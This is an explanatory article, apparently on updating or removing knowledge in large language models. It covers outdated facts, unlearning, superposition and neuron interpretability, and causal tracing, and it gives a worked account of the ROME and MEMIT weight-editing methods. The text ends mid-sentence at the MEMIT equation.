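# Replacing parts of a large AI model to update what it knows and values

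## What it would mean to replace a part of a model's knowledge

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on an enormous body of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. In training, it learns much of what the text is about, including names, dates, chemistry, how to write Python and which jokes people find cruel. Its parametric knowledge is whatever it can state or use from its trained weights alone, without looking anything up. Replacing part of that knowledge means changing one piece of it in a finished model, such as a fact, a subject or a moral judgement, and leaving the rest as it was. This is much harder than updating an encyclopedia, because a language model doesn't have separate entries to edit.

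On 20 July 2026, Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer and became the United Kingdom's seventh prime minister since 2016 (Lawless, 2026, *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*). To update a reference book, an editor would replace Starmer's name with Burnham's in the article on the United Kingdom, then follow the cross-references to the list of past prime ministers, the leader of the Labour Party and Starmer's biography. She could search for "Starmer" to find anything she missed, and her edits would not change unrelated articles, such as the one on Portugal.

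Six weeks after the handover, the AI company Anthropic released a model whose training data, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, ended in June 2026. The data could include Starmer's announcement that month that he would resign, but not Burnham taking office. The quickest repair is to put the news in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Anthropic does this for some events, and used one such notice to inform Claude of a suspension connected with export controls that came after its training data ended. But the notice doesn't change the model itself, so if it is removed, the model is as out of date as before.

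### The machinery

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest models have trillions of them. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers, usually dozens, each with two blocks.

The attention block moves information between positions in the text. In "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is", attention carries something about the United Kingdom forward to the word "is", where the model has to produce a name. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector x by one matrix of weights, damps some of the results with a simple function σ, and multiplies by another matrix:

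MLP(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x)

Each block adds its output to the vector it received. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Starmer" or "Burnham" gets the highest probability.

Pretraining sets the weights. Developers run trillions of tokens through the network, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. A sentence about Starmer changes a vast number of weights, and sentences about cricket and tax law change the same ones. There is no record of which sentence caused which change. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from October 2025, Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, called what the weights hold a "hazy recollection" of the training documents. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, said that the 70-billion-parameter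 version of Meta's Llama 3 has room for about 0.07 bits per token of its training text. By contrast, the model holds about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in the prompt, which is also why a notice in the prompt works as well as it does.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Companies use it, among other methods, to turn a text predictor into an assistant. It can change every weight in the network, including those unrelated to the purpose of the fine-tuning.

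Two designs offer something closer to a separable part. A LoRA adapter leaves the main weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. Where the original model has a d × d matrix W, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × d, and r is small. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the addition has 131,072 numbers, under one per cent of W's 16.8 million. Removing it restores the original model exactly. A mixture of experts replaces the single MLP block in a layer with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Despite the name, nothing in ordinary training makes an expert specialise in a subject such as British politics or organic chemistry.

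Both could be what engineers call modules. A module is a designated set of parameters, or an attached store of information, that someone can add, remove or replace without retraining the rest of the model.

### Facts, domains and judgements

Who holds the office of prime minister is a well-defined piece of knowledge. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) defines such a fact as an entity paired with a relation (United Kingdom, head of government), plus a dated list of who has held the position. The fact has drifted for a given model if the holder at the model's training cutoff differs from the holder now. This definition separates several kinds of wrong answer. Once the office has changed hands, a model with a June 2026 cutoff might wrongly answer "Starmer", who was in office at the cutoff, "Rishi Sunak", who had already left by then,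 or someone who never held the post. Someone editing a single fact has a clear target, because anyone can look up the correct answer.

Encyclopedic knowledge covers a whole domain, such as British politics, with its parties, its biographies, and the rules for removing a leader. Nobody can list everything in such a domain, and it overlaps with history, law and geography, so it is hard to say where it ends. For example, Shi's doctoral dissertation, *Breaking the Language Model Monolith* (2026), describes a test in which a model must forget the Harry Potter novels but keep fan-written material about the same characters.

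A model's knowledge also includes judgements about what is good, bad, permitted or harmful. For example, Burnham took over mid-parliament, two years after an election that Starmer had won, and a user might ask whether he should have called a new one, or whether a faked video of him would be fair satire. The model's answers to such questions carry judgements, as do its refusals, warnings and choice of adjectives. Some of these judgements come from pretraining text and others from deliberate later training. Anthropic, for instance, describes post-training Claude Sonnet 5.5 towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. A change to these judgements can't be checked against a reference table, as a change of office-holder can.

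### Why people want replaceable parts

The most ordinary reason to replace part of a model's knowledge is that some of its facts are out of date. In DW's 2025 study *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists at the German broadcaster found assistants still naming Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. In the international version, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers and found major accuracy problems in a fifth of them, though that category includes both outdated and invented claims. Outdated answers come with no sign of uncertainty. Elbadry and colleagues tried to detect outdated facts in six models using standard checks on correctness, uncertainty and consistency, which scored 0.49–0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier trained on the models'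 internal activations scored 0.80–0.93, so the activations contain some information about which facts are likely to be out of date that the standard checks miss.

Private and copyrighted text is another kind of material that a developer may need to remove. Models memorise personal emails, medical records and books, and Shi points out that the owners of this material have no practical way to confirm that a developer used it or to have it removed. Shi and co-workers built a detection method that found strong evidence that OpenAI's GPT-3 had trained on a substantial part of Books3, a collection of copyrighted books. Retraining from scratch without the disputed text would remove its influence, but few developers would pay to do that for each request.

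So far, developers have usually dealt with a model's hazardous knowledge by restricting access to it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, safeguards flag certain questions on biology and cybersecurity and route many of them to less capable models. The knowledge stays in the weights, and legitimate researchers have to apply for adjusted access. If developers could remove the dangerous knowledge, they would have less need for these safeguards.

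Norms also change, usually without a specific date. United States federal law replaced the term "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in 2010, but decades of medical and legal writing use the older term as a neutral one, and models can still be trained on that writing. A developer who wants a model to follow the newer usage, and the attitude behind it, has to counteract a large body of text that nobody will go back and correct.

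### The cognitive core

Karpathy told Patel that pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills the network with knowledge, and it builds small circuits for reasoning. He would keep the circuits and remove most of the knowledge, leaving what he calls a "cognitive core". He thinks the knowledge may be holding models back, because they rely on it and then do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. A model can recite a random string after training on it once or twice, which no person can do. Karpathy considers this human weakness an advantage, since it forces people to look for general patterns.

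He guessed that a good core might need only a billion parameters, against roughly a trillion for the leading models of the time. The core would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up. To build one, he proposed using existing models to cut the pretraining data down to its "cognitive components", then training a small model to imitate a larger one. Updating the prime minister's name would be easier with such a system, because the name would be in an outside document that someone could edit.

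Karpathy was speculating in conversation, and he hedged his claims. When Patel suggested that the core might be far smaller, Karpathy replied that a practical model needs some basic curriculum of knowledge, because you "can't think in your head" if you have to look everything up. He had also written, in a July 2024 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data.

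Goedecke worries about this entanglement in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, a reply to an earlier statement of the idea. People learn a technique from concrete examples and can apply it generally only after much practice. The technique may still depend on those examples, so that removing all knowledge of them would remove the technique too. Goedecke also suspects that good reasoning needs broad abstractions, which small networks may not have room for. He cites Anthropic research in which a large model had internal patterns for "animal" and "pet" where a small one had only "dog".

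Goedecke has no experiment either, but he fairly presents evidence for the other side. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored about 44% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and a Gemma model 58 times smaller later scored about 65%. Because MMLU also tests general knowledge, the comparison shows that small models have improved, but not that their reasoning has become separate from their factual knowledge.

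The dispute over whether knowledge can be separated from reasoning matters more for removing a whole domain than for updating who is prime minister. A model's ability to do algebra is unlikely to depend on what it knows about Keir Starmer. But removing virology might also remove some of the statistics and experimental reasoning that the model learned from virology papers. Whether recall and reasoning use different weights is an empirical question, and they may be separable in some parts of a model and not in others.

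### Five tests of a replacement

The editor with her reference book gets five things more or less for free. A replacement inside a model has to earn each of them:

1. The old content is gone. No rewording of the question brings back Starmer as the current prime minister.
2. The new content is used. The model names Burnham when asked, and also addresses a letter to him when a user wants to write to Downing Street.
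3. What follows from it changes too. Burnham now leads the Labour Party, and the prime minister before the current one is Starmer.
4. Unrelated content stays. The president of France, long division and the model's manners are as they were. Researchers call this locality.
5. The change survives later training.

When a fact is superseded, an updated model should stop giving the old answer as the current one but retain it as a fact about the past. For example, it should retain the fact that Starmer was prime minister in 2025. A private medical record should be removed completely. Shi's dissertation sets a strict standard for this, under which nobody should be able to tell from the model's statistics that the record was ever in the training data. Almost all of the eight removal methods tested there failed, often because they pushed the probability of the forgotten text below what a model that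 had never seen it would assign, which revealed the removal.

A right answer also doesn't prove that the wrong one is gone from the model. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 8,746 changes of office-holder. In 4–10% of the cases where a model could produce the newer name at all, its weights held both names and it favoured the old one when asked the plain question. Putting a date in front of the question recovered the newer name in 61–81% of those conflicts. These models had learned both names in ordinary pretraining, not through editing, but an edit may likewise only change which of two stored names the model favours.

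A model is least like a book on the third test, because its cross-references are not written anywhere. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured what a model treats as the current year in two ways: by asking it, and by giving it openings such as "In 1960 there" to find the year at which it switched from "was" to "is" or "will". Across 351 target years, telling the model in its prompt that the year was different changed the stated year in 94.6% of trials but the year implied by the verbs in only 1.7%. A test that only asked for the year would have missed that the verbs had barely changed. Editing the weights to change the verbs moved the implied year to within six years of the target but left the stated year almost untouched.

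There is a tradeoff between removal and locality. In Shi's comparison, the methods that removed knowledge most thoroughly also did the most damage to general ability, and the less damaging methods left traces of what they were supposed to remove.

A replacement has to survive later training, which is easy to overlook because the change can look perfect at first. Developers keep training their models for unrelated reasons, such as improving their coding, and that training changes the same shared weights. A batch of news stories from 2025 could make the model more likely to name Starmer again. Shi's dissertation reports a related problem, that every method it tested got markedly worse as removal requests accumulated. Storing the change in a LoRA adapter protects it only while the weights beneath it stay fixed, because the adapter's matrices are trained to fit one particular model.

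## How a trained network stores facts

Much of what researchers know about factual recall comes from interfering with a network while it answers. They overwrite one vector in one layer, at one word, then let the rest of the computation run and see whether the answer changes. Such experiments on GPT-style models, many of them by Geva, Meng and their colleagues in 2022 and 2023, give a fairly consistent account of how a model completes a sentence such as "The United Kingdom's prime minister is".

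### Recalling one fact

In that sentence, "United Kingdom" comes before "prime minister". Information in these models flows only from earlier words to later ones, so the vectors at "United Kingdom" can't depend on which attribute the sentence will need. Instead, MLP blocks in the early and middle layers add many attributes of the country, such as its continent, capital, currency and who governs it, to the vector at the last token of its name. Researchers call this step subject enrichment.

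Before enrichment, the first layers have to identify the subject, whose name often spans several tokens. Adding up evidence from each token isn't enough, so the network needs a step that responds to the whole name. Suppose a neuron gives a score to each first name and surname, and fires for a basketball player when the total passes a threshold. If it fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, their totals add up to more than twice the threshold. "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" contain the same four scores, so the neuron must also fire for at least one of them.

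In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found signs of such a step. They ran varied prompts about each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, and ranked every MLP neuron by how strongly and consistently it fired at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model from Alibaba, the top-ranked neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the entities. The top neuron for Barack Obama stayed the same for most misspellings and rewordings of his name.

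The network also has to process the relation, here "prime minister". Attention carries information about the relation to the last token, "is". Some neurons in Meta's Llama 2 models respond to a particular relation regardless of the entity, and deactivating more of these neurons impairs the model's recall of more facts involving that relation.

In the later layers, attention heads at the token "is" use the relation to select the matching attribute from the enriched vector at "Kingdom" and copy it forward. The remaining layers turn this attribute into a high probability for "Starmer". Some of these heads also store associations between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so even a simple fact can depend on MLP weights in several layers and on attention weights in others.

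### The MLP block as a memory

The formula for an MLP block, MLP(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x), can also be written one neuron at a time. If k_i is row i of W_in and v_i is column i of W_out, then

MLP(x) = σ(k_1 · x) v_1 + σ(k_2 · x) v_2 + … + σ(k_n · x) v_n

Each term represents one neuron. Its key, k_i, is a pattern, and the product k_i · x is large when the incoming vector matches that pattern. Its value, v_i, is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the output in proportion to the match. Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that MLP blocks work as key-value memories in this way. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total. Its blocks use a variant of the formula in which the activation can also be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its value. Researchers call the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles.

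On this view, an editor could find the key for the United Kingdom's government and change the value paired with it. The best-known methods of weight editing are based on this idea. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, called the underlying theory an oversimplification and found that the same methods could change a model's grammar, such as whether a noun agrees with the word before it. The weights hold patterns in text, and only some of those patterns are facts.

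Researchers accept the formula, which is only algebra, but disagree about whether each key and value has a meaning a person could name and whether each fact is stored in a single term of the sum.

### Superposition

For several years, most researchers doubted that individual neurons had such meanings. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited that neuron when arguing that neurons are the obvious unit but not a natural one for people to understand. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across many neurons.

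Suppose each feature j has a direction f_j of length 1, and the vector at some word is a sum of active features, x = Σ a_i f_i. The network reads feature j with a dot product:

f_j · x = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (f_i · f_j)

The second term is interference from the other features. It vanishes if all the directions are at right angles, but a space of n dimensions has room for only n such directions. Far more directions fit if they only have to be nearly at right angles, so the network can represent many more features than it has dimensions. The interference stays small as long as few features are active at once.

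Astral Codex Ten's 2023 explainer, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, shows how two neurons could represent five concepts, including "dog" and "apple". It also describes a tiny model that Anthropic trained, which had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. Even if each feature used only one neuron, the average neuron would represent about 13 features.

Superposition would make clean removal impossible. If two neurons represent five concepts as evenly spaced directions in a plane, deleting the direction for "dog" leaves only a line, and the other four concepts collapse onto it. Switching off one of the neurons does similar damage. In a large model the overlaps are much smaller, but deleting any feature's direction still shifts every feature that overlaps with it, including many unrelated ones.

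The usual response was to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which represents the activations as a combination of features from a much larger set, with only a few active at a time. The autoencoder only approximates the original model, so its errors also affect any edits that rely on its features.

### The case for clean neurons

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of neurons that account for a behaviour. They tested each circuit by replacing the activation of every neuron outside it with that neuron's average and checking that the behaviour remained. They then replaced the activations inside the circuit instead and checked that the behaviour disappeared. For choosing between singular and plural verbs in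 Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, matching the best results from sparse autoencoders. Earlier comparisons had measured the output of the MLP block, after its neurons' contributions had been combined. Measuring each neuron's activation before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The researchers also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They identified 257 neurons and selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas, one for saying a capital and one for saying Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. For most of the 50 questions of this type, adjusting just one neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

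Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many neurons that look mixed started by detecting one thing and expanded to related things. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

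Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. In smaller versions of the network, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of one kind of car. Under superposition, unrelated concepts would be expected to share a neuron instead. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

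Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report firmer measurements in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that has a rare second use for tornadoes.

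inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons has a clear meaning, that is a lot of neurons to take into account when editing a fact.

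### One job, many facts

A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still add only one concept to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel.

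That neuron also shows why researchers can't always remove a single fact by deleting a neuron, even one with only one job. Deleting it to remove the model's knowledge of who wrote the Gospel would also damage its knowledge of the password tool, and perhaps of other people named John. Facts are also often spread across neurons, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them to make a model answer a factual question wrongly. Most of those neurons represented ideas connected with the fact, so a researcher can use them to see how the model recalls it. But each fact is a particular combination of neurons that the model also uses for other things.

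The nearest thing to an exception is the set of neurons that Yona and colleagues found for individual entities. When they multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3, which is more drastic than switching it off, the model's score on recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump fell only to 0.996 from 1.0. The same kind of intervention worked selectively for 131 of the 200 entities.

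They then tried the reverse, replacing the entity's name with "X" and activating that entity's neuron at that position. On questions the model could answer with the name in place, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron.

These neurons give control over an entity as a whole, not over single facts about it. Suppressing the Obama neuron makes the model worse at recalling his wife, his birthplace and his presidency. Suppression seems to block access to those facts without erasing them, since the neuron identifies Obama so that later layers can supply the details. The effect was weaker in the other model families tested, and all 200 entities were famous.

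### Where a fact is and where to edit it

If experiments can locate a fact, it seems obvious to edit it there. The standard locating method, causal tracing, comes from Meng and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It takes three runs of the model:

1. The researcher runs the prompt normally and saves the vectors at every layer and token.
2. She runs it again with random noise added to the subject's name, so that the model loses the answer.
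3. She repeats the noisy run but restores one of the saved vectors, and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers.

Recovery was strongest in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues edited MLP weights in those layers, and the model gave the new answers.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a fact to a layer shows where to edit it. They traced individual facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, then tried editing them at different layers. The strength of the tracing result at a layer had almost no relation to how well an edit worked there. They could often change a fact by editing a layer where tracing had found little sign of it. Some layers were better to edit than others, whichever fact they were changing.

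Editing one layer can change a model's answer even if the old fact is stored elsewhere, because each layer adds its output to a running total. The edited layer can push the total towards "Burnham" strongly enough to outweigh a push towards "Starmer" from another part of the model. But the old association may be untouched, and a differently worded question could bring the old answer back.

Guo and colleagues replied in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that the problem was how researchers had located the facts. They aimed their changes at the MLP layers that do the lookup during subject enrichment, instead of at the parts that most affect the final output. Their edits held up better when they changed the format of the question or tried to retrain the old knowledge back in. An editor can install a new answer in many places, but knowing how the model looks up the old answer seems to help in removing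 it.

### The reversal curse

From an encyclopedia entry that names Burnham as prime minister, a reader can learn both who the prime minister is and what office Burnham holds. A language model that learns a fact in one direction doesn't reliably learn it in the other. Berglund and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies", then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one.

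The same asymmetry appeared in facts a model had learned from ordinary training. GPT-4 could name the mothers of celebrities such as Tom Cruise 79% of the time, but when given the mother's name, it could identify her famous child only 33% of the time.

The recall process helps explain this. Training on sentences that begin with Hawthorne's name teaches the network to enrich "Hawthorne" with what he composed, but not necessarily to enrich the title of the piece with his name. Recall in each direction may need its own changes to the weights. After a replacement, a model could therefore say that Burnham is the prime minister when asked about him, but still answer "Starmer" when asked who the United Kingdom's prime minister is.

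The problem is much smaller when the relevant sentence is in the prompt, where a model can usually read it in either direction. The experiments in *Latent learning* (2025) similarly suggest that models use information in the prompt more flexibly than what they learn in their weights, which may be too closely tied to the task or format in which they learned it.

Left-to-right training is probably part of the cause of the reversal curse. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie and colleagues trained a model to fill in missing words at any position instead of always predicting the next one. Given a line from a Chinese poem, the model was better than GPT-4o at producing the previous line but worse at producing the next. For most left-to-right models, the practical remedy is to state the fact in both directions in the training text. Famous facts already appear both ways on the internet,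 so the curse mostly affects obscure facts and newly taught ones.

### Do reasoning and facts use different weights?

Karpathy's cognitive core depends on how a trained network stores facts. The most direct evidence is in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), in which Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried to separate memorised text from general ability inside a trained model. They started from the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction.

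A small change to the right weights will ruin a memorised passage. But different passages depend on different directions in weight space, so the loss averaged over a large body of text is nearly flat along each of these directions. It stays curved along directions that many texts share. Removing the flattest directions should therefore remove a lot of memorised text and leave shared abilities mostly intact.

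To estimate the curvature for a weight matrix W, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model. They recorded the activations a entering the matrix and the error gradients g at its output, and computed the averages A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. If v_j and u_i are the eigenvectors of A and G, with eigenvalues μ_j and λ_i, then W splits into simple components:

W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

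The estimated curvature of each component is λ_i μ_j. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two of the three matrices in each MLP block of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. They used examples of memorised text only to choose the layers and settings.

Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it could complete 3.4%. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

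| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics involving arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The gap between the second and third rows is good evidence for a partial separation. The model could still find and use a fact in the text it was given, but it had become worse at recalling one from its weights. The damage also varied by type of fact. Recall of common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while recall of company chief executives fell by 78%.

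The edit damaged the model's arithmetic, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep the reasoning and discard the facts. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on a set of harder mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Merullo and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may have memorised sums much as it memorises facts, or it may calculate properly using narrow, specialised directions that look flat on average. In either case, the edit did not cleanly separate reasoning from knowledge, and most factual recall survived it.

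A smaller experiment targeted specific facts to test the "digital metabolism" hypothesis, which holds that a model must be made to forget facts before a pure core of logic can emerge. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, so that a simple classifier could no longer read the targeted facts from its deep layers. Accuracy on those facts fell below 7%, and the model began to write out its working on school mathematics problems without being asked to. The researchers suggest that it was making up for lost recall with explicit reasoning, but they haven't established the cause, and writing more steps doesn't show that the model reasons better.

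Knowledge can affect reasoning even when the prompt contains everything a model needs. *MemoReason* (2026) tested models on questions about documents and found that they did worse when the real entities in those documents were replaced with fictitious ones. On the reasoning questions they then got wrong, the models gave the original real-world answer only 1.0–3.2% of the time, so the drop probably wasn't mainly due to their recalling that answer instead of using the document. Familiar names seem to help models reason in some less direct way, which could be a problem for a core with very little knowledge of the world.

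Other researchers have approached the question by building small models from the start. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters for about $1,500. They trained it only on instructions paired with responses, rather than raw internet text, and used 40 billion distinct tokens, a tiny amount by current standards. The network reuses its weights in repeated cycles, with one module updating quickly and another slowly, so it can do more computation without more parameters. It scored 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 60.7% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. These scores were competitive with those of open models two to seven times its size.

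Most of the improvement came from the training method. With the same amount of computation, an ordinary transformer of the same size scored 48.4% on GSM8K when trained to predict all the text, and 75.1% when trained to predict only the responses and allowed to read each instruction as a whole. The new architecture added about nine points. This supports Karpathy's suspicion that ordinary pretraining uses much of its computation to learn things that reasoning doesn't need. But a model that scores 60.7% on MMLU has also learned a lot of facts, so HRM-Text is better described as a small, cheaply trained model than as a core without facts.

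In *VibeThinker-3B*, Zhang (2026) proposes the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, which holds that reasoning with checkable answers can be compressed into a small core, while broad knowledge needs many parameters to cover its facts, concepts and rare cases. The evidence is a model with 3 billion parameters that scored 94.3 on the 2026 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and solved 96.1% of recent programming problems that it hadn't seen. These results match or beat those of much larger models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and largely answer Goedecke's worry that small networks lack the room for good reasoning, at least in mathematics and programming. The scores show that the reasoning fits in 3 billion parameters, but not that it uses different parameters from the facts the model also holds.

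## Rewriting a single fact in the weights

Making a model name Burnham instead of Starmer requires new values for some of its weights. Fine-tuning finds these values through many small adjustments. Locate-then-edit methods calculate them directly, by treating one matrix in an MLP block as a memory and solving an equation for the change that stores a new entry. The best known of these methods is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in the same paper as causal tracing.

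### The edit as an algorithm

ROME changes only W_out, the second matrix in an MLP block, written here as W. It treats the activations of all the layer's neurons as a single key, k, and the block's output as a single value, v, so that Wk = v. Each key is a pattern across thousands of neurons, unlike the one-neuron keys that Geva and colleagues proposed, and the keys of different facts overlap.

For the prime minister, the procedure has four steps:

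1. **Choose the place.** The editor picks a middle layer and the last token of the subject, "Kingdom".
2. **Read the key.** She runs the model on text ending in "United Kingdom" and records the activations that enter W at that token. She averages them over about 50 short random openings, so that the key doesn't depend on the words that come before the name.
3. **Find the value.** She leaves the weights alone and uses gradient descent to adjust the block's output at "Kingdom" until the model completes "The United Kingdom's prime minister is" with "Burnham". The result is v*. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "United Kingdom is a", so that it still treats the United Kingdom as a country.
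4. **Change the weights.** She solves for a new matrix that returns v* when it receives k.

Causal tracing is a poor guide to the best layer to edit, so editors often try several. Park and Jo (2026) did this in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, which studies models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. The last token of the subject was again the best place to edit, and the best layers overlapped only partly with those that tracing identified. Edits with one-token answers worked well, but those with longer answers often failed. Park and Jo had optimised v* with the whole answer blank, whereas the model fills in a longer answer over several steps, with some of the words already in place. Including partly filled answers in step 3 prevented many of these failures.

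### Solving for the new weights

Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys of everything W already stores, and V the matrix of their values. ROME assumes that pretraining left W as the best least-squares fit between them, which means that

W KKᵀ = V Kᵀ

The new matrix Ŵ should keep the error ‖ŴK − V‖² as small as possible while satisfying Ŵk = v* exactly. Adding this constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, and setting the derivative to zero gives

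Ŵ KKᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ. The solution is therefore

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The change is a rank-one matrix, a column multiplied by a row. The column is proportional to v* − Wk, the difference between the desired output and the current one. The row determines how much of that difference is added to the output for any other key. C tilts the row away from the directions of common keys. Nobody has a list of all the keys in K, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

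A memory with two neurons and two outputs is enough to show the effect. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns whatever it receives. Let k = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1), and suppose C weights all directions equally. The update is then

(v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Here v* − Wk is (−1, 1) and the row is (1, 0), so the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It returns (0, 1) for k, as intended.

A similar fact, such as who leads the Irish government, might have the key (0.6, 0.8). This key's overlap with k is 0.6, so it receives 0.6 of the change. Its output shifts by (−0.6, 0.6), from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4), even though the edit wasn't meant to change the fact about Ireland. A key at right angles to k, such as (0, 1), keeps its old output. How local an edit is depends on how much the keys of other facts overlap with the edited fact's key.

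Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they wrote, such as "Pierre Curie worked in medicine". False statements are a demanding test because the model initially gives them a low probability. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, ROME succeeded on nearly all the original prompts and on 96.4% of rephrased ones. On prompts about similar subjects, the model gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer also succeeded on the original prompts, but the score for similar subjects dropped to 40.4%.

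The generated text shows what that drop can mean. After another method, MEND, edited Curie's profession, the model also put the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine. After the ROME edit, it still called him an astronomer, a mistake it had made before the edit. A fact and its reverse need separate ROME edits, the same limitation seen in the reversal curse.

### Many facts at once

ROME works poorly for a long list of changes. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used it to insert 10,000 real facts into GPT-J one after another. The edited model answered 21.0% of the questions about those facts correctly, fewer than before the edits, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

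Their own method, MEMIT, solves for the whole batch together. K₀ and V₀ are the old keys and values, and K₁ and V₁ are the new ones. MEMIT looks for the matrix that minimises the total error on both:

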